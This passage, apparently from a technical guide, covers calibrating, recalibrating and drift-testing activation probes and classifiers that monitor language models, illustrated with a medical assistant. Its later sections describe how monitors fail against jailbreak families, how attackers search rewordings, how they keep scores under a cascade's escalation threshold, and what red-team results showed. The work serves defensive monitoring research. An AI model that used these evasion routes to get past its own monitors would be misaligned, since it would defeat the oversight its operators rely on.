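The guarantee assumes that the values of U are independent draws from one distribution until the change. An operator who labels a sample has to keep the sampling plan fixed, since a new plan could change that distribution and trigger an alert. Improved calibration can also trigger an alert. The test becomes less sensitive after a long stable period because the bets adapt slowly and the new cases gradually become part of the reference group.

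Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams of a numerical prediction task. It raised a false alert in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 labelled cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space and spread. ADWIN, an older detector, had fewer false alerts (0.9%) and shorter delays (27, 27 and 115 cases), so the reason to choose PITMonitor is its unlimited guarantee, which ADWIN lacks. Delays would probably be longer for a probe, whose outcomes are yes or no, because nearly all the labels would be "compliant" and give the operator little information.

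*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two similar betting tests to help identify the cause of drift. One examines only the inputs, and the other compares predictions with labels. When the first detects a change, the second starts giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If only the second test raises an alert, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both raise alerts, the new inputs may be too different from the calibration cases for reweighting to work.

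Prediction-powered monitoring reduces the number of labels needed by having another model judge many unlabelled cases. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

judge's estimate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − judge's estimate) on labelled cases

Suppose a judge model estimates that the probe is wrong on 1.0% of 15,000 unlabelled responses. On 1,000 labelled responses, the judge estimates 0.9%, but the true rate is 1.3%. Adding this 0.4-point difference to the 1.0% gives a combined estimate of 1.4%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same traffic.

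In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn this estimate into an anytime-valid test that raises an alert when the average error since launch is clearly above the original error plus a tolerance. They monitored a small language model answering questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error crossed that limit at step 280. The alert came at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about step 450.

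The saving is therefore modest, and Zhang and colleagues set the allowed chance of a false alert at 25%, which is high for a live system. Because the test averages errors since launch, it also reacts slowly in an old deployment. If the error rate jumps by 10 percentage points after 1,000 good steps, the average takes another 1,000 steps to rise by 5 points. The operator can restart the test periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alert. Monitoring misses and false alarms separately also makes sense, because false alarms make up most of this probe's errors.

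### Matching the repair to the change

Recent labels, weighted by how the operator sampled them, usually narrow down the cause.

| What the labels show | Likely change | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds wrong by a constant, same false-alarm and detection rates | New base rate | Shift the Platt intercept |
| Probabilities too extreme or too moderate, same ranking | Scores on a new scale | Refit the whole map and reset the threshold |
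| More false alarms from a known kind of input | New mix of inputs | Reweight the calibration cases |
| Lower AUROC, or many violations with low scores | New relation or new kind of violation | Retrain the probe, then recalibrate |

If the review of flagged responses confirms that violations have risen from 0.5% to 1.45% of traffic, the intercept has to rise by the difference in log-odds, about 1.07. A response that used to have a 2.0% chance of being a violation now has a 5.5% chance. This adjustment requires estimating only one number, while refitting the slope as well requires more examples of violations. A ranked threshold set for a false-alarm budget can stay the same.

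The operator can estimate the new base rate from the flag rate alone by treating the probe as the labeller in the formula above. With 2% of responses flagged, a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% detection, the estimate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 1.45%. But this assumes the false-alarm rate hasn't changed. If false alarms caused the jump in the flag rate, the correction would lower the threshold and produce even more of them.

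Operators can correct for a change in the mix of inputs by reweighting the calibration cases. Each case gets a weight equal to its density ratio, which is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were at calibration. Suppose 20 of 2,000 compliant calibration responses were to nurses, but nurses now receive 10% of compliant responses. Each nurse's case gets a weight of 10, and each other case gets a weight of 0.91. If the old threshold flags six of the nurses' cases and 20 of the others, the weighted false-alarm rate is (60 + 18) / 2,000, or 3.9%. The operator then raises the threshold until the weighted rate is back to 1%.

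Weighted conformal prediction also includes the new case, with its own weight, as if it scored above the threshold. For a nurse's response, this uses 10 of the roughly 20 units of weight that a 1% budget allows, leaving room for only one nurse's case from the calibration set. The threshold for nurses then depends on very few examples, so labelling a few hundred more of their responses would be better. Reweighting can't help if the calibration set contains no nurses. It also assumes that the distribution of scores and labels within each group hasn't changed, and the guarantee is only approximate when the operator has to estimate the weights.

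Frequent recalibration weakens the 95% guarantee on false alarms. As *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes, the guarantee covers one threshold, not a series of redeployments. With twelve independent monthly recalibrations, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its false-alarm budget could be as high as 46%. Keeping that chance below 5% for the year raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 to 546 compliant units each month.

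### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some systems update the threshold after every case to keep the alarm rate constant. If q is the threshold, α the target rate and e is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

where η, the gain, sets the speed of adjustment. An alarm raises the threshold, and each case without an alarm lowers it slightly. Adaptive conformal inference applies the same kind of update to the confidence level of prediction sets, with e equal to 1 when a set misses the true label.

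Summing the updates shows that the number of alarms above target always equals the change in the threshold divided by η. As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must therefore equal α, however the traffic changes. Meeting this rate does not guarantee that the alarms are correct. The version with labels controls coverage, but only on average over time, and even a useless probe can reach its coverage target, as explained earlier.

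*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) shows how this mechanism hides slow faults. A permanent jump of δ in the scores produces about δ/η extra alarms, where η is the gain, and then the alarm rate returns to normal. A gradual rise of c per case adds c/η to the alarm rate, however far the scores move. If the medical assistant's scores rose by 2 over 30 days and the gain were 0.01, the probe would raise about 200 extra alarms, or about seven a day on top of the usual 1,345.

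Detection can fall sharply. Suppose scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier example, and the compliant scores rise by one standard deviation while the noncompliant scores stay the same. The threshold rises to keep the alarm rate constant, and detection falls from 70% to about a third. In Atarmla's simulation, which had a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations never took it above 14%.

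If a monitor has to tolerate every harmless drift of up to v per case, no test of the scores alone can reliably detect a fault that moves them by up to 2v per case. A fault of +2v combined with a harmless drift of −v produces the same scores as a harmless drift of +v. Labeling the responses can distinguish the two cases, because it shows whether the high-scoring ones are violations.

An operator who uses such a threshold should record its position and limit how far it can move without a review of new labels. When monitoring the alarm rate, the operator should also set the margin for chance variation to reflect that each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. In windows of 800 cases, Atarmla found a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with the 1.06 expected under independence. A detector with the correct margin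 caught all 40 simulated drifts that added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, while one that assumed independence caught none. Neither raised a false alert in 40 runs without drift.

### Probes that go stale when the model changes

A probe's weights correspond to directions in one model's hidden states. Further training can change which directions carry the information the probe uses, even if the model's answers look much the same.

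Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights (LoRA) did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Merging the add-on weights into the model made almost no difference.

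| Probe | Tests with AUROC down by 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes requests | 21% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests that should be refused | 8% | −3.3 points |

The detection figures are rough because a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to only one or two cases in test sets this small. They also depend on setting a new threshold for each updated model. An operator who kept the old threshold could exceed the false-alarm limit as well, as happened with the models trained on a stronger model's outputs.

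A probe's AUROC loss after one model update is a poor predictor of its loss after another. Duan's refusal probes, trained on XSTest, were the most stable, with a median loss of 0.005 across all updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) followed a similar procedure on the same benchmark, but its standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 after fine-tuning on refusals.

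An updated model usually still encodes the information a probe detects. In Duan's tests, retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An operator can also repair the old probe without new labels by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applying the probe to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 stale cases Duan tried. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The operator has to keep a copy of the old model to do this, and still needs fresh labels to set the threshold.

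Bakker and Louizos built probes that are less sensitive to model updates. The probes represent each text by the angles between its hidden states and those of a few hundred fixed reference texts. After the same updates, these probes lost at most 0.042 when they used hidden states from several layers. Recomputing the reference texts' hidden states with the updated model did not reliably help and sometimes made the loss larger.

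The same method lets an operator move a probe to a different model, but less reliably. For unsafe responses, the average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was not used to develop the probes, it was only 0.575 and 0.669. The operator of the medical assistant should therefore run a new model on recorded prompts before launch, label a sample of its responses and calibrate on that sample.

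### When to recalibrate

The operator should measure the probe's error rates again, and recalibrate if they have changed, after any of these events:

- a change to the model's weights, system prompt or tools, although quantization alone may need only a quick check
- a change to the probe, its layer, the rule for combining token scores or the strength of steering
- a new wording of the rule or the labelling guide
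- a launch in a new language or to a new group of users
- an alert from a sequential test, or a clear change in the share of reviewed alarms that are correct
- a self-adjusting threshold moving beyond its limits
- a fixed period, such as three months, without any of the above, because slow drift may not set off an alert

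## What thresholds are worth against adversarial inputs

The repairs for drift assume that future violations will resemble recently labelled ones. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption by trying different wordings and keeping those that get past the probe.

### Detection estimates and false-alarm limits

A measured detection rate is an average over the violations in a test set. A probe that catches 70% of the medical assistant's violations misses the other 30%, and a determined user can search for those. A parent whose answer the system withholds may rephrase the question. If each new wording independently had a 30% chance of getting a dose past the probe, at least one of five tries would succeed 83% of the time. Once people share a wording that works, the probe misses nearly every violation that uses it. If 500 such violations a day were added to the usual 500, overall detection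 would fall from 70% to about 35%.

Collecting more violations of the old kind doesn't make a threshold reliable against attackers, because they choose inputs based on how the probe scores them. Conformal coverage for violations also fails, because it requires new violations to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and the attackers' violations are not. Reweighting the calibration cases to correct for this would require knowing in advance which inputs attackers will choose.

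A false-alarm limit can still hold against adversarial inputs, because it depends only on compliant traffic. If ordinary users behave as before, a threshold certified for a 1% false-alarm rate still flags at most 1% of their responses. But attackers can change the precision of the alarms, and they can overload reviewers by setting off alarms on purpose.

The limit also requires that attackers haven't tampered with the calibration set. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) protects against tampering by assuming that an attacker has altered at most k calibration cases and using the worst quantile this allows. Altering k cases can move a ranked threshold by at most k places, so an operator who would normally use the 13th-largest compliant score, but suspects up to five altered cases, can keep the false-alarm guarantee by using the 8th-largest.

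Reviewing borderline cases may not catch the attacks a detector misses. *Confidently Wrong* set thresholds for three text-based detectors of prompt injection at a 1% false-alarm rate, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of these attacks, but the average predicted probability for missed attacks was never above 1%. Reviewing cases with middling probabilities would have caught few of them.

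Like other errors on rare violations, such misses barely raise the expected calibration error. One detector in the study had a calibration error of 0.06 on attacks and benign cases together, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

### Detection by attack family

Tehabsim and colleagues tested their detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, none adapted to the detectors. Attackers who take a detector into account have evaded activation-based monitors, so this was a relatively easy test.

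The table shows detection rates for MTK, the detector that compares each prompt with benign and malicious reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set its thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffixes (one of two families) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
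| Evolved templates | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| Divided requests | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

The average detection rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one attack family, and an attacker needs only one family that works. On Mistral, the detector caught every suffix attack but only about one in nine of the evolved templates. On Llama-2, the pattern was nearly the reverse.

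The operator could not have predicted the low detection rate from AUROC. On Llama-2, the suffix family had an AUROC of 0.942. If scores followed normal curves with equal spread, that would imply a detection rate of about 73% at the measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The actual detection rate was 11.4%, but it was 100% at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 7.6%.

Such a jump can happen when all the attacks have nearly the same score, which is plausible here because the prompts in this family share one underlying request. An AUROC of 0.942 then means that about 5.8% of benign prompts score above the attacks, a figure between the two false-alarm rates.

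Random variation in the calibration sample can therefore determine whether the detector catches such a family. With about 1,000 calibration prompts, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts could easily flag from 3.7% to 6.4%, a range that includes 5.8%. On Llama-3, where the AUROC is 0.918, the corresponding point is about 8.2%, so the detector would miss the family with almost any calibration sample.

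The repeated request doesn't explain the low detection, because detection was also low when Tehabsim and colleagues applied the same kind of suffix to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% without the suffixes.

With false alarms limited to 1%, the best detector that reads model internals, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. At this limit, the linear probe caught no suffix attacks on any of the four models, though for different reasons. On Mistral, it ranked these attacks well (AUROC 0.968) and caught 46.6% of them when the limit was 5%. On Llama-3, its AUROC was only 0.586, so a moderately lower threshold would not have helped.

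### Adding examples of one attack

When operators discover a new attack, they may want to add examples of it to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, whose reference data contain 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples resembling the suffix family and reset the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. For comparison, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts.

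| Model | Suffix family, ordinary replacements | Suffix family, suffix examples | Other eleven families, ordinary replacements | Other eleven families, suffix examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The examples greatly improved detection of the suffix family on three models. On two of those, average detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, the examples didn't help with the suffix family, and detection of the others collapsed.

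Each figure is an average over only three sets of reference data. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference data was drawn, even with the same test prompts. The trade-off may be larger or smaller for a linear probe, which uses its training examples differently. An operator who adds examples of a new attack should therefore measure detection again for every known family at the new threshold.

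### Red-team results from two developers

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their cyberattack probe on two sets of disguised attacks. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the purpose. The known jailbreaks seem to have made attacks easier to detect, since the probe missed 8.6% of undisguised short attacks.

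These miss rates also affect how much warning an operator gets. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker using known jailbreaks would set off about 40 alarms before the first miss, while one using the purpose-written prompts would set off only one or two. An operator who counts alarms per account could stop the attacker using known jailbreaks long before an attempt got through, provided all the attempts came from the same account.

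Language models prompted to act as classifiers have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the purpose-written attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%. One of the other probes missed 3.9%, but it flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack its production system, which combines a probe with a second classifier. They found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

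| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| System | A probe that reads prompts | Language model, probe and second classifier |
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What counts as a failure | One attack prompt below the threshold | One attack that works on more than five of eight questions |
| Failures divided by | Prompts in a fixed test set | All attempts, including early experiments |
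| Alarms on ordinary traffic | 0.7% of short prompts, 1.2% of long ones | 0.05% of all traffic |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The two developers' results don't estimate comparable quantities. A red-teamer might make thousands of attempts while developing one attack, so one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean the system stops all but one in 198,000 harmful requests. In a separate test on recorded jailbreaks, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's best probe on its own. That is more than 2,500 times the rate of one in 198,000, mostly because the two rates measure different things.

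Inaccurate judging can distort a comparison even when the quantities being compared match. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems. An automated judge that is 80% accurate on both reports average success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

Comparing Anthropic's own systems is more reasonable, but the vulnerability counts are small. The previous generation had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if attempts were independent. The cascade of two language models had five in 569,000, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the production system's. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between the earlier and later tests.

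Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. In the paid programme, nobody found an attack that got the two-model cascade to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Dividing a budget among attack families

An operator can't apply a different threshold to each attack family using a single score, because ordinary prompts don't belong to any family. Separate thresholds require separate scores, such as those from one probe per family, and the probes' false alarms can add up.

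Dividing a total budget of 1% equally among twelve probes gives each about 0.083%. Certifying all twelve thresholds with 95% confidence would take about 6,600 compliant cases, compared with 299 for one threshold at 1%. As with repeated checks in a conversation, dividing the budget wastes part of it if the same harmless prompts set off several probes.

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids this waste by putting the scores on a common scale, using each score's mean and spread on benign prompts, and taking the highest. The operator then calibrates this maximum as a single score, which accounts for the overlap and needs only one threshold.

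Setting budgets by family assumes that future attacks will belong to a known family. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to detect attacks that don't. For each known source of attacks, the method calculates the share of that source's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. It combines this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if every known source fits poorly three times in a row. Every source must fit poorly because an attack from one known source normally looks unlike attacks from the other sources.

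This method detected 45.8% of new sources, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Added to an existing detector, the two versions caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. But the method assumes a stream of attack prompts that come from one source for a while before switching to another. Ordinary users' prompts also don't fit any known attack source, so an operator would have to limit the test to accounts already under suspicion.

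### A second, different classifier

A weak classifier can be useful if it catches attacks that the main one misses. At the 1% budget, the perplexity detector of Tehabsim and colleagues caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average. But it caught every suffix-family attack on three models and 25% of them on Vicuna, where the linear probe caught none.

On Llama-2, the probe caught 36.3% of attacks on average. Flagging a prompt when either detector raised an alarm would have increased this to at least 44.6%, counting only the gain on the suffix family. The false-alarm rate would have been at most 1.8%, the sum of the two detectors' measured rates. Catching the suffix family with MTK alone required a false-alarm rate between 5.4% and 7.6%.

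Two classifiers that each catch 70% of attacks catch 91% together if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same ones. Anthropic's evidence that its probe and text classifier complement each other comes from recorded attacks. Attackers who face both will look for inputs that pass both, and these may be more common than they were among the recorded attacks.

Classifiers with different designs can also miss the same kind of attack. The detectors in *Confidently Wrong* missed planted instructions that changed a model's behaviour without containing anything harmful, and a general language model acting as a judge had the same weakness.

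In a cascade, an attacker only has to keep the probe's score below the escalation threshold, because the second classifier never runs on cases that score below it. An operator can run both classifiers on everything, which takes more compute, or run the second on a random sample of low-scoring cases. Sampling won't stop most attacks, but it can show that the probe has started to miss them.

### Conformal methods for bounded changes

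Robust conformal prediction assumes that an attacker can change an input by at most a distance r. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains the basic method, which is to find the largest change in score that such an attack can cause and move the threshold by that amount.

This is easy to calculate for a linear probe if r is a distance in the hidden states. If the probe's weights have length ‖w‖, the raw score can fall by at most r × ‖w‖. With ‖w‖ = 0.5 and r = 2, the operator lowers the threshold by 1 so that the probe still catches any violation it would have caught before the adversarial change. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If compliant scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2%.

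For more complex classifiers, researchers often add random noise to the input, because the average result then changes only gradually as the input moves. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, show that a single noisy copy of each input is enough. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and coverage without an attack is at least 1 − α, coverage under attack is at least

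Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies this formula to coverage of violations.

| r/σ | Guaranteed coverage under attack, if set to 95% | Setting needed to guarantee 95% | Minimum violations for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 98.4% | 62 |
| 1 | 74% | 99.6% | About 245 |
| 2 | 36% | 99.99% | About 7,500 |

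More noise makes r/σ smaller, but it also makes violations harder to distinguish from compliant cases, so the prediction sets can become too large to be useful. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version of an early noise-based method often produced trivial sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues' guarantee averages over the random noise, so the system has to draw new noise for each input. An attacker who faced the same noise every time could break the guarantee.

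*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the ordinary prediction sets unchanged and calculates how far their coverage could fall, for every attack size at once. It does this efficiently for networks designed so that their output can't change faster than a known rate, but ordinary language models aren't designed this way.

All these guarantees depend on choosing r, which is much harder for text than for images. A small change to an image's pixels usually leaves its content the same, but an attacker can reword an entire prompt and still ask for the same dose. The medical assistant's operator could measure how far known rewordings move the hidden states and choose r to cover them. The guarantee would not apply to a new rewording that moved them further than r.
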